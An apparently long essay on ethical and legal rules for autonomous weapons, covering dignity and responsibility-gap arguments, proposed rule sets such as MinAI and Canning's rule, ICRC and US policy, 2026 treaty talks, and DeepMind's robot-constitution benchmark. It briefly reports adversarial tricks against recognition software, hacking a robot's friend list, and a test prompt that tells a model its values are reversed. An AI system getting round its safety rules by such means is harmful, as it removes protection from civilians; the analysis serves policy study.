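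But mercy of this kind is unreliable. Walzer also retells a First World War story in which Robert Graves, looking through a telescopic sight, saw a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. A soldier who may spare a man because he looks like a fellow creature may also decide that men of another race or religion don't look like one.

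Even so, soldiers can have discretion to spare people without having discretion to abuse them. The law already forbids them to attack protected people but lets them hold fire against lawful targets. The 2006 survey suggests that soldiers break this prohibition, but a machine could enforce it. If a person could stop any attack but couldn't order one that the rules forbid, they could still show mercy and would have much less opportunity for cruelty. This requires someone who is watching and has time to intervene, so it wouldn't work for a weapon that is out of contact.

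Arkin counts reluctance to kill among soldiers' failings, citing a study from the Second World War in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned that figure. But if soldiers are at all reluctant to kill, an army that replaced them with robots would lose that restraint along with their rage.

### Does killing by algorithm violate dignity?

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people and states have a duty not to hand a machine the authority to start using lethal force. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death, as Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) reports. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points. The shared argument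 is something like this:

1. A killing respects the victim's dignity only if someone who understands the value of a life has decided that this person may die.
2. An autonomous weapon doesn't understand the value of a life, and the officer who launched it hasn't considered this person.
3. Therefore the killing violates the victim's dignity, even if it is lawful.

As it stands, the first premise also condemns artillery. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away knows nothing about the individual men in it, yet few people think all artillery is an affront to dignity. Defenders of the argument could answer that the gunner has decided to attack that trench, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill someone its own side didn't know existed. This difference is real, but it depends on how the army uses the weapon. An officer who sends it after one enemy formation for ten minutes has chosen what to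 attack, much as the gunner has.

Robert Sparrow grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than its critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings, but he still thinks something is wrong with it. He argues that soldiers must stand in a personal relationship even to the enemies they kill, and that a robot interrupts this relationship, so that in some sense nobody decides whether the target lives or dies. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a robot could interrupt the relationship unless it were a full moral agent, in which case it could itself respect the target. If the robot is only a tool, they argue, the relationship still holds between the target and whoever used it.

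Skerker and colleagues' own explanation is that soldiers are parties to a kind of contract. Soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand what a life is worth. A robot can't understand this, so an army that sends one breaks the contract. They offer this mainly to explain why many people find such weapons grotesque, and they leave aside the more complicated case of conscripts. The account explains that feeling rather well, but it is less clear why anyone should accept the contract's terms. Soldiers have lived with mines for generations, and a volunteer might prefer an opponent that reliably recognised surrender.

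The dignity argument is stronger against police robots than against military weapons. Heyns applied the phrase "affront to human dignity" to law enforcement, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). A police officer must judge what one particular person is about to do, so a suspect has a much better claim to individual attention than a soldier in a trench.

These weapons may also harm the people who use them. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic killing by machine dehumanises the killers as well as the targets, because authorisation and routine wear down the killers' moral restraint. One of Howard's students suggested removing the operator if remote warfare dehumanises them. Howard doubts that it does, because drone operators often watch a target for hours and see his wife and children. If he is right, full autonomy would remove the person who knew the target best.

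### Who is answerable for the death?

In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine learns to behave in ways that its makers couldn't predict, so that nobody can fairly take the blame. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons three years later. Skerker and colleagues set out his argument in steps, which come to this:

1. It is wrong to wage war unless we can fairly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause.
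2. We cannot fairly hold the programmer or the commander responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, and there is nobody else.
4. Therefore it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

Fixed rules weaken the second premise. If a weapon kills someone by following its rules, the people who wrote and approved those rules could have foreseen the death. Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that even Sparrow would blame negligent programmers. The responsibility gap remains where the rules depend on learned software. If a recognition network passes every reasonable test and then misclassifies a wedding as a convoy, perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

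The first premise seems too strong, because it would also condemn weapons with human crews. When a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, Central Command found no negligence. Bombs sometimes miss because a part that passed every inspection fails. We regret such deaths and try to prevent more, but we don't usually conclude that the whole war was impermissible just because nobody was to blame for them.

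The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the third premise instead. It argues that useful military robots will sometimes err, so engineers should build them to respond appropriately to blame. That might make the robots better at their job, but it would probably give a bereaved family little comfort.

The responsibility gap would hardly matter for a weapon that made no mistakes. Purves and Jenkins ask why we should worry that nobody could take the blame for an error that never happens. The officer who launched such a weapon could say that he had sent it to kill the soldiers in that valley and it had done so. For real weapons, a state could decide beforehand that whoever launches one answers for what it does. This would be harsh on an officer whose weapon failed in a way he couldn't have foreseen, but he would know before launching it that he would be held responsible.

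## Which other rule sets have been proposed for the machine?

Arkin's governor needs facts about the target, the surroundings and the likely harm before it lets a robot fire. Several people have proposed shorter rules that need fewer facts because they allow fewer targets or protect fewer things.

### Weapons as the only targets

John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed a rule in a slide presentation, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*. He complained that each armed unmanned vehicle had an operator "welded" to it to prevent accidental killings, which made the vehicles too expensive to use in large numbers. His rule was to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". A robot could attack a tank or a rifle by itself, but an operator would have to take control before it could target a person.

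The law doesn't require a robot to target a weapon rather than the person holding it. Canning quotes an Air Force lawyer who says that an army may often target either one, and that legally "there's no difference". Canning wanted to give up some lawful targets in the hope of disarming enemies without killing them. The robot would warn the enemy that it was about to destroy his weapon, and perhaps drive him away from it with a non-lethal device. If he kept using the weapon instead of abandoning it, he would die.

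Canning's rule could work quite well for a gunner who can run away from his mortar. It is much harder to destroy a rifle without injuring the man holding it, and a submarine's crew can't leave when it is attacked. One of Canning's precedents is CAPTOR, an American mine that listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a homing torpedo. It targeted a machine, but a hit could have killed everyone inside. Canning accepts that people may die as a "secondary consequence" of such attacks, so for crewed vehicles his rule affects what the robot aims at more than who is killed.

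He also points out that anti-personnel mines cause far more debate than anti-tank mines, and takes this as support for targeting the bow rather than the archer. But he says the essential problem with anti-personnel mines is that they stay lethal for decades, which is also true of ordinary anti-tank mines. A better explanation for the difference may be that anti-tank mines take more weight to set off, so a person on foot rarely triggers one. That is a reason to choose triggers that civilians rarely set off, whether the target is a person or an object.

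The robot must also recognise weapons, which Canning expected to take a combination of radar, infrared and other sensors. A tank is fairly easy to recognise. But a shepherd's rifle is not a military objective, so the robot would still need to know whose rifle it had detected. A defender of the rule can reply that the shepherd would also get a warning and would lose his rifle rather than his life, which is a good reply if he understands the warning and puts the rifle down.

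Canning's slide on protecting the robot has a bigger gap. He writes that anyone who fires at the robot has already shown hostile intent, and he lists "kill the source" as a response. The source of rifle fire is a person, so this exception could cover the people whom the rule leaves to human operators. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), which proposes a list of "switch rules" for lethal weapons, has a similar exception that lets a weapon attack an aggressor or "their supporting structures", which might include a house the aggressor is firing from.

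### A veto on human orders

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz (2018) propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, in which people choose the target and the weapon can only call off an attack. An officer orders the attack in the usual way. If the weapon then detects a protected object or behaviour that nobody expected in the target area, it abandons the attack and follows a preset safe procedure. The protected list includes emblems such as the red cross, the locations of hospitals and other protected sites, and signs of surrender.

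Galliott and Scholz contrast this simple veto with Arkin's governor, which they call "maximally-just" because it is meant to work out everything that is ethically permissible, including whether force is proportionate. They think armies have a moral duty to install the veto because the technology already exists. The fuller system might do more good, but they don't think armies are obliged to build it, and they worry that its complex reasoning could introduce fatal errors.

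*AI in Weapons*, an earlier conference paper by Scholz and Galliott, claims that such a weapon "will never take active lethal or non-lethal action to harm protected persons". This is true only in the sense that the weapon never picks them as targets. If an officer mistakenly orders a strike on a hospital and the software misses the emblem, the weapon destroys the hospital.

The veto is meant to add a second check to the operator's own. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) lists every combination of what the operator and the machine might perceive. A protected site loses its protection only if both miss it. In an invented example where the operator misses 10% of protected sites and the machine misses 20%, both would miss only 2%. As with the two Patriot batteries, this calculation assumes that their errors are independent, but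 dust can hide a site from both at once. The operator may also grow careless because the machine is there. If he began to miss half of the protected sites, both would miss 10%, the same share he missed alone before the veto was added.

A second check is still worth having if most wrongful strikes are mistakes. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents with civilian casualties, and report that human error caused the vast majority. But the veto wouldn't catch every such error. Galliott and Scholz give the example of a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. A passenger train carries no protective emblem and can't surrender, so their weapon would probably have hit it too, unless an engineer had added trains to the list.

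The veto will also stop some lawful attacks. Lin and colleagues list a robot "refusing an otherwise-legitimate order" as a risk of military robotics. Devitt and colleagues expect natural errors of this kind to be infrequent but give no rate.

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) proposes a veto for ordinary guns. Software would keep a gun locked except in the few places and for the few purposes its owner is allowed to use it, so it would stay locked in a supermarket car park, for example. This is the opposite default to a MinAI weapon, which carries out the attack if it detects nothing. But the software would have to determine whether the owner was acting in self-defence, which is much harder than detecting a red cross.

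### What engineers have built

Devitt and colleagues ran a standard object detector on video of a mobile military hospital. It found the tents and trucks and the red crosses on them. If the box the software draws around a cross lies inside the box around a tent, it is simple to infer that the cross is on the tent. In trials on surrender, a classifier picked out a person with a white flag, another with his hands behind his head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from an AK-47. These examples show that recognition is possible in some conditions, but the team published no error rates.

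Emblems are much less reliable at night, because a coloured sign may not stand out on the infrared sensors that many armed forces use. According to Devitt and colleagues, American forces in Afghanistan and a Saudi-led coalition in Yemen attacked hospitals that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. The hospitals were also on no-strike lists. A list stored in the weapon might protect hospitals better, because nobody in a hurry could forget to check it. Devitt and colleagues would also let hospitals identify themselves by digital message, using an open standard called Whiteflag.

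Athena AI is the closest thing to a product. An Australian company of the same name developed it from 2018, based partly on Galliott and Scholz's ideas. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes software that flags signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and injuries. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers wrote a 70-page framework for it, which the team reviews every six months. Athena only alerts the operator, who can ignore the alert, so it lacks the veto that Galliott and Scholz proposed. Bornstein works for the company, and the article reports no results from the independent evaluation.

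Companies have since promoted the software for other purposes. In 2023 the American drone-maker Red Cat licensed it for a military drone, to identify "weapons, humans and other targets at night", according to sUAS News' *Red Cat and Athena AI Announce Breakthrough Artificial Intelligence and Computer Vision* (2023). Skyborne (2023), which makes a small armed drone, says in its slides that Athena will shorten the time between detecting a target and acting on it. Neither company says it has removed the protective functions. But software that identifies people in order to protect them can also be used to target them, and the buyer decides how to use it.

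### False crosses and hidden crosses

An enemy could paint a red cross on a tank to escape attack. This is a war crime, but some would do it anyway. Devitt and colleagues reply that good software would also recognise the tank's shape and detect the conflict. Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also limit the veto to *unexpected* signs, so officers who have already established that a cross is false can still attack.

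Because of that limit, MinAI would not stop an officer who knows that a building is a real hospital and orders an attack on it anyway, since the hospital's emblem would not be unexpected. MinAI therefore guards against mistakes much better than against crimes, although it would keep a log for investigators.

An enemy could also hide a real emblem from the software. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on stop signs, and a classifier read every sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Another team then used a detector, which must find the sign in the scene before identifying it, and it recognised every stop sign. Galliott and Scholz conclude that the first experiment was probably faulty, because the researchers had cropped the images perfectly by hand. They admit that more research is needed, since a better trick might still work. They would publish the code and images so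 that anyone could look for weaknesses, though this would also let attackers practise on them.

### Asimov with "friend" for "human"

The National Interest's *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics* predicts that the American military will replace "human" with "friend" in the first of Asimov's Three Laws. A robot then may not injure a friend, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The article would leave Asimov's later law about protecting humanity "on the shelf" as too obscure to use. The "third offset" was a Pentagon effort, announced in 2014, to regain a military lead through robotics and other new technology.

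The change answers Singer's objection to the First Law. It also makes recognition easier for the robot, since friends can carry transponders or markers. According to sUAS News, Athena's software can already pick out the infrared beacons and light markers that troops use to identify themselves.

The article warns that an enemy could hack the robots and turn them on their owners. An enemy who added himself to the list of friends would gain the First Law's protection. A worse fault, which exists even without tampering, is that the rule doesn't protect civilians, enemy medics or prisoners, because they are not friends. And because the robot must also prevent harm to its friends, it has a reason to shoot anyone who might threaten them.

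The term "friend" may never have been meant to replace the laws of war, and the article treats the definition of an enemy as crucial. A rule against shooting one's own side is worth having, but other rules would have to protect everyone else. An army could count civilians as friends, but civilians don't carry transponders, so a machine that relied on transponders to identify friends would not recognize them.

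### An armed truck beside a clinic

Suppose an armed drone finds a pickup truck with a heavy machine gun parked beside a clinic with a red crescent on its roof. The driver climbs out, raises his hands and stays next to the door. The truck is still a military objective, but the clinic is not. The driver has clearly signalled surrender, so on Sparrow's account the drone's owners have a duty not to attack him.

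| Rule set | Truck | Driver | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canning's rule | Permits attack | Forbids targeting him, but leaves open killing him as a side effect | Forbids targeting it, but leaves damage open |
| MinAI | Permits an ordered attack unless the veto applies | Forbids attack if the weapon recognises the surrender | Forbids attack if the weapon recognises the clinic and nobody expected it |
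| *Humanitarian Algorithms* | Permits a pre-programmed attack | Forbids attack once he has complied with a demand to surrender | Forbids attack if the programmed laws of war cover it |
| First Law with "friend" | Permits attack | Leaves open | Leaves open, unless friends are inside |
| Arkin's governor | Permits attack only with an order to engage and acceptable harm | Forbids attack | Forbids damage |

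Under Canning's rule, a missile aimed at the truck would still kill the driver, even though he has abandoned his weapon as Canning wanted. A programmer could add a rule that the drone must wait until nobody is within 50 metres. The drone would then have to detect people, but it wouldn't have to identify them.

Under MinAI, the outcome depends on what the officer knew. If he knew about the clinic when he ordered the strike, only the driver's surrender can stop it. The drone also needs to keep a record of the surrender. If it checks each video frame separately, the driver may lose his protection when he lowers his arms to walk away.

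The "friend" rule gets more dangerous if a friendly patrol is coming down the road. The machine gun could harm the patrol, so the drone might have to destroy the truck immediately, while the driver is beside it.

### How much do narrow rules guarantee?

In these examples, the rules that need the least information also protect the fewest people. The "friend" rule may need only a radio signal, but it would let the drone kill the driver and destroy the clinic. Arkin's governor protects both if other software recognises the surrender, the map is correct and somebody has estimated the harm.

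Narrow rules are also easier to test. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple measure, but an engineer can still measure how often a detector misses a red cross at a given distance in daylight, because every test has a clear right answer. No similar test shows whether a weapon recognises excessive harm. Surrender is probably the hardest item on MinAI's list, even though the rule is short.

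A gap in a narrow rule is much more dangerous when the rule permits an attack than when it adds an extra veto. MinAI adds a check to a decision that a person has already made, so if the software never worked, the patients in the clinic would be about as safe as they are now, as long as officers hadn't come to rely on it. Canning's rule lets the machine attack without that person, so nobody decides the questions that the rule leaves open, such as how much damage to the clinic is acceptable.

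An army could combine the rules, so that a drone may attack only weapons, must check for friendly forces, and must stop if it detects an emblem or a surrender. This would handle the truck fairly well, but it wouldn't protect a family in an unmarked house next door. Each check would also block some lawful attacks by mistake, and four independent checks that each blocked 5% would together block about 19%. An army could probably accept that for a drone that hunts parked trucks, but not for a gun that defends a ship against missiles.

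## Should the rules bind people instead of machines?

Some roboticists think that rules for armed robots should bind the people who build and use them, because people decide which checks go into a drone that hunts trucks, where it flies and how long it stays there. Nobody can put a robot on trial or make it pay compensation. A robot is legally a product, so when it hurts someone, investigators look for whoever designed it badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it.

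### Three laws of responsible robotics

Robin Murphy and David Woods built this idea into the replacement for Asimov's laws they proposed in 2009. They object to the First Law mainly because it makes the robot responsible for safety.

| Law | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| First | A robot may not injure people or let them come to harm | People may not deploy a robot unless it and those working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics |
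| Second | A robot must obey people | A robot must respond to people as their roles require |
| Third | A robot must protect itself | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly |

To meet the new first law, Murphy and Woods want robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box and to return home if they lose their radio signal. They also want a written safety plan, and suggest that developers imagine what a panel of experts would write about the robot after an accident. A developer can't escape blame by saying that a particular fault was unpredictable, because something will almost certainly go wrong. By that standard, the people who let a Patriot battery treat a missing radio reply as evidence of an enemy should have expected a friendly aircraft's transponder to fail at some point.

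The new second law addresses Singer's worry that anyone could give Asimov's robots orders. A robot could ignore a hacker, or ask a junior officer to have his superior confirm a request. But on a battlefield, the robot would also have to distinguish a medic or a prisoner from a fighter, so the law doesn't avoid the problem of recognition.

The third law is mostly about handing over control. Murphy and Woods note that abrupt handovers between machines and people contribute to accidents, and they don't think a person should always be able to take over. Some aircraft software, for example, blocks commands that would endanger the plane. A weapon that gave its operator only two seconds before impact to make a decision would hardly satisfy this law, since the operator couldn't do anything useful in that time.

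Only the first of these laws is addressed directly to people. The other two describe how a robot must behave, although its designers have to make it do so. None specifies whom a weapon may attack, so an army could field an autonomous weapon without breaking any of the three if the weapon met the legal and professional standards. Murphy and Woods were writing about robots in general, and their laws are more useful as a guide to careful engineering than as limits on force.

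### The British principles

In September 2010 two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, held a meeting of engineers, lawyers, social scientists and artists. The group published five principles online the following year. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them and describes them as rules for designers, sellers and users, because "robots are simply tools".

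Under the first principle, nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. The second makes humans responsible for what robots do, and the third requires robots to be safe and secure. The fourth forbids designs that deceive vulnerable users, for example by making them believe a toy has feelings. Under the fifth, it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register, like the one for cars, that an injured person could consult.

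Bryson (2016) explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the group insisted on human responsibility because the academics thought people identify too readily with robots. They worried that this would let companies and governments blame a robot for harm that those organizations had themselves caused.

The first principle is fairly strict for civilian products. Boden and colleagues present it as a condition for robots to be accepted in civil society, and accept that companies would lose some business because of it. The group deleted a phrase that would have let owners build self-defence into their robots, so a delivery robot couldn't give thieves an electric shock.

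For armies, the national security exception makes the principle mostly ineffective, because a government can say almost any weapon serves that purpose. Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, criticizes the principle on ethical, legal and other grounds, focusing on security and armed conflict. It is also unclear whether a designer who ignores the word "should" has broken a law or only behaved badly. The group didn't intend the principles as firm laws, so they don't settle what rules an army must follow.

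### The Red Cross limits

In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, A News reports. A weapon is unpredictable here if its users can't adequately understand or foresee its effects, which could well be true of one that keeps learning in the field.

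Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended four kinds of restriction on the weapons that remain:

- Users should limit the types of target.
- They should limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- They should use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- People should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting targets to "military objectives by nature". A tank or a warship is military by nature, but a bridge becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. This limit would rule out the propane tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as targets, even if an army had been storing fuel there.

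The ban on targeting people resembles Canning's rule, but it binds armies. It rules out some otherwise lawful attacks. For instance, soldiers defending a base against infantry couldn't let a gun choose its own human targets, even if the attackers were clearly fighting. They could still use the gun if a person approved each attack, but that might be too slow against a large assault. A small country facing a large army may find the ban the hardest part of the proposal to accept.

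Most of the other limits match the conditions in which weapons with fixed criteria have worked best: against missiles, for short periods, and in places with little else to hit. These limits are rules for people, but they don't replace rules for machines. An officer who must keep a weapon inside a 10-kilometre square will usually load the square's coordinates into it as a fixed rule.

### Directive 3000.09

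The United States regulates its forces through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding to launch the weapon, as long as the commander understands what it will do where it is used.

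The 2023 version also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that people can understand. If a weapon can't complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. Supervised defences such as Phalanx don't need this review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

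"Appropriate" is a standard, so the directive can cover both a ship's gun and a long-range drone. But the department decides what is appropriate, and because the directive is departmental policy, a later defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### A supplier's limits

A company can also set rules for an army through its contract. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its contracts for artificial intelligence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run them.

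The department replied that it had no interest in using the models for those purposes, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. In late February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

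Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons after review. The best argument for the limit is that a supplier may know more than its customer about how often its model fails. The best argument against it is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army needs to know that its software will remain available during a war.

A buyer can also easily escape a contract's limits if another supplier will accept fewer. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, although it said the agreement contained similar limits. Even a firm refusal by one supplier does little about weapons that run on another's product.

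### What the experts agreed in September

A treaty would bind every state that joined it, whichever supplier its army used. The CCW's expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a set of elements for a possible instrument, and adopted them by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Its chair summarised them the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Besides the characterization of the weapons, they include:

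- prohibitions and regulations based on international humanitarian law;
- a requirement of human control and judgement, to ensure that attacks comply with the law;
- measures to reduce risk, which depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The Italian delegate said that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that the text shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control, and that it allows a weapon to act by itself within limits a person has already authorised. On that reading, an officer who writes a fixed list of rules before launch may already be exercising control.

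The text changed considerably in the final days. The UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a revised draft that it circulated on 3 September, and Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it blames Russia and the United States, among others. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects may preserve some of what "predictability" would have covered, but it is harder to see what replaces "traceability", which helps investigators reconstruct an attack.

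The experts also removed references to design and development, whereas Murphy and Woods put much of the responsibility on developers. France listed several subjects that still need work, including how to test these weapons, how to review them after modifications, and how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission, which determines whether its rules stay fixed after launch.

### The mandate without a decision

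By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. Support had grown quickly since a year earlier, when Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a majority can't impose a treaty on the rest.

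Human Rights Watch reports that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked the review conference in November for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

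The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Both are right about the mandate, which allows for a treaty but does not guarantee one.

### For and against binding rules

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the existing laws of war fully apply to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for additional bans. It expects the weapons to reduce harm, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines to a treaty, The Straits Times reports. At the meeting, it called for more detailed legal and technical work, and for voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. India did not want to stigmatise new technology or impede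 legitimate research, and stressed that states face different security threats.

Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, and nobody in Geneva seriously disputes that. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians is unlawful to use in a town, whether or not a treaty specifically covers it. The states that want new rules say the existing ones don't settle enough. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, some of these states see gaps in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Austria worries that without new rules, each state will develop its own interpretation. That worry is reasonable, since Russia and the United States could both promise "human control" and mean quite different things by it.

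A specific ban would also be easier to check than a general duty to obey the law. If a treaty forbade autonomous weapons that target people, inspectors who found one could establish a breach without deciding whether an attack was excessive. They would still need access to the software, because the same drone may be able to run with or without an operator's approval. Turkey, which opposes a binding instrument, doesn't want the text read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

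It is also unclear how much a treaty would achieve without the countries most likely to use the weapons, a problem the Mine Ban Treaty already has. South Korea wants every major state in the process, but waiting for everyone lets any one of them delay the rules indefinitely. Switzerland suggested a compromise with binding and non-binding parts. This could work if the binding part contains the limits on targets, area and time, but it would work much less well if that part only repeats existing law.

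### Can a commander answer for the machine?

Rules for people work only if someone can fairly be held responsible for breaking them. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a draft clause under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but added that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control. An officer who sends a weapon after a class of targets may not know which ones it will attack, but he can often foresee the risk.

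Let *r* be the number of wrongful attacks the weapon makes per square kilometre per hour, *A* the area it searches and *t* the time it spends there. If *r* stays roughly constant, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

*r* × *A* × *t*.

In an invented example, *r* is 0.001 wrongful attacks per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.005, or one in 200 missions. If it searches 500 square kilometres for two and a half hours, the expected number is 1.25 per mission. The officer can't know who the victims will be in either case, but on the second mission he can hardly claim that their deaths surprised him. Halving both the area and the time cuts the expected number by three-quarters, which is a good reason for the Red Cross limits on both.

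The officer needs a reliable figure for *r* in the place where he uses the weapon. If nobody has measured it, it is fair to hold him responsible for launching the weapon without knowing it. If someone measured it carefully and the weapon still destroys a family's car on a short, well-planned mission, he has taken a small risk that many people would consider reasonable. A criminal court would probably acquit him, since most war crimes require intent or at least recklessness.

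The law on command responsibility doesn't help much either. It punishes a commander who knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them. A machine can't commit a crime, so the prosecutor has to show that the commander's own decision to launch was wrong. Some of the responsibility gap therefore remains. States could narrow it by agreeing to compensate victims of every wrongful attack, even when no officer was at fault. The family would then get some compensation, and the army would have a financial reason to keep *r* low.

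Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, worries that robots replace responsible agents with machines that aren't responsible. When a commander sends 30 soldiers into a village, each of them can refuse an unlawful order and can be tried for obeying it. If he sends 30 robots instead, those soldiers are no longer in the chain of responsibility. A register of the people who built, approved and launched the robots would make the rest of the chain easier to trace, but none of those people would be in the village to refuse an unlawful order.

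The people who remain may also try to blame one another. Murphy and Woods observe that after accidents manufacturers still commonly blame human error, even when the system was operating autonomously. A fair division would make the manufacturer answer for the error rate it reported, the officials for approving the weapon, and the commander for where and how long he used it. The experts removed design and development from the September text, which left more of this burden on the commander. He usually can't inspect the recognition software and has to trust the error rate he is given.

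## Does revising the rules help, and who should be able to do it?

People who are accountable for a machine will sometimes want to change its rules. This has become much easier because language models can apply rules written in plain English, so someone can change what a robot is allowed to do by editing a sentence. One of the roboticists Singer quoted in 2009 thought nobody could program such rules. The most direct evidence on whether editing the rules helps comes from tests of everyday safety, with questions about kitchens and toddlers rather than weapons.

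### The DeepMind experiment

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language for the model that directs or checks a robot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares 339 of them. People wrote some, including the Three Laws and the Hippocratic Oath, and software wrote many of the others. The software took ordinary photographs of homes and offices, added a hazard such as a chainsaw on a table, and wrote rules to prevent an accident.

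The test questions came from similar pictures, hospital records of injuries, and ethical dilemmas, many based on science fiction. One question describes a robot sorting rubbish beside a curious child, with an instruction to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. The benchmark has 1,140 human labels that mark such instructions as desirable or undesirable. A constitution's score is the share of cases in which the model agreed with the human labels.

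The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with people 83.6% of the time with no constitution and 85.1% of the time with the Three Laws. If the scores rest on all 1,140 labels, the gap is about 17 answers. The questions also differed. Without a constitution, the model judged whether an instruction was undesirable, and with one, it judged whether the instruction broke the rules. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the Three Laws help. With only "Do no harm" as its constitution, the model agreed with people 86.3% of the time, and Sermanet and colleagues suspect that such results mostly reflect the model's own good judgment.

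They therefore added a second condition, in which the prompt told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. Any remaining agreement should then come from the rules. The score fell to 33.6% with no constitution and 65.1% with the Three Laws. This is a useful test of how much guidance the text contains, but a less realistic test of a hacked robot, because a model that really had bad values might ignore the instruction to obey its constitution.

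### Amending a rule by counterexample

The team also had a language model revise the rules automatically:

1. The model takes a rule and invents a situation in which the rule breaks down.
2. It amends the rule to handle that situation.
3. It repeats the process with the amended rule, ideally until it can't find another counterexample.

For example, a robot that strictly obeyed the First Law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because cutting the patient open injures him. The amendment required the robot to minimise harm instead.

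The table compares the Three Laws with a set of 32 rules that the software generated from pictures. Each score is the average across the normal and reversed conditions.

| Rounds of amendment | Three Laws: score | Three Laws: characters | Generated set: score | Generated set: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 370 | 68.7% | 2,990 |
| 1 | 69.7% | 650 | 76.9% | 5,813 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 760 | 77.9% | 9,852 |
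| 5 | 68.3% | 806 | 80.6% | 33,776 |
| 10 | 67.7% | 1,101 | 81.3% | 66,803 |

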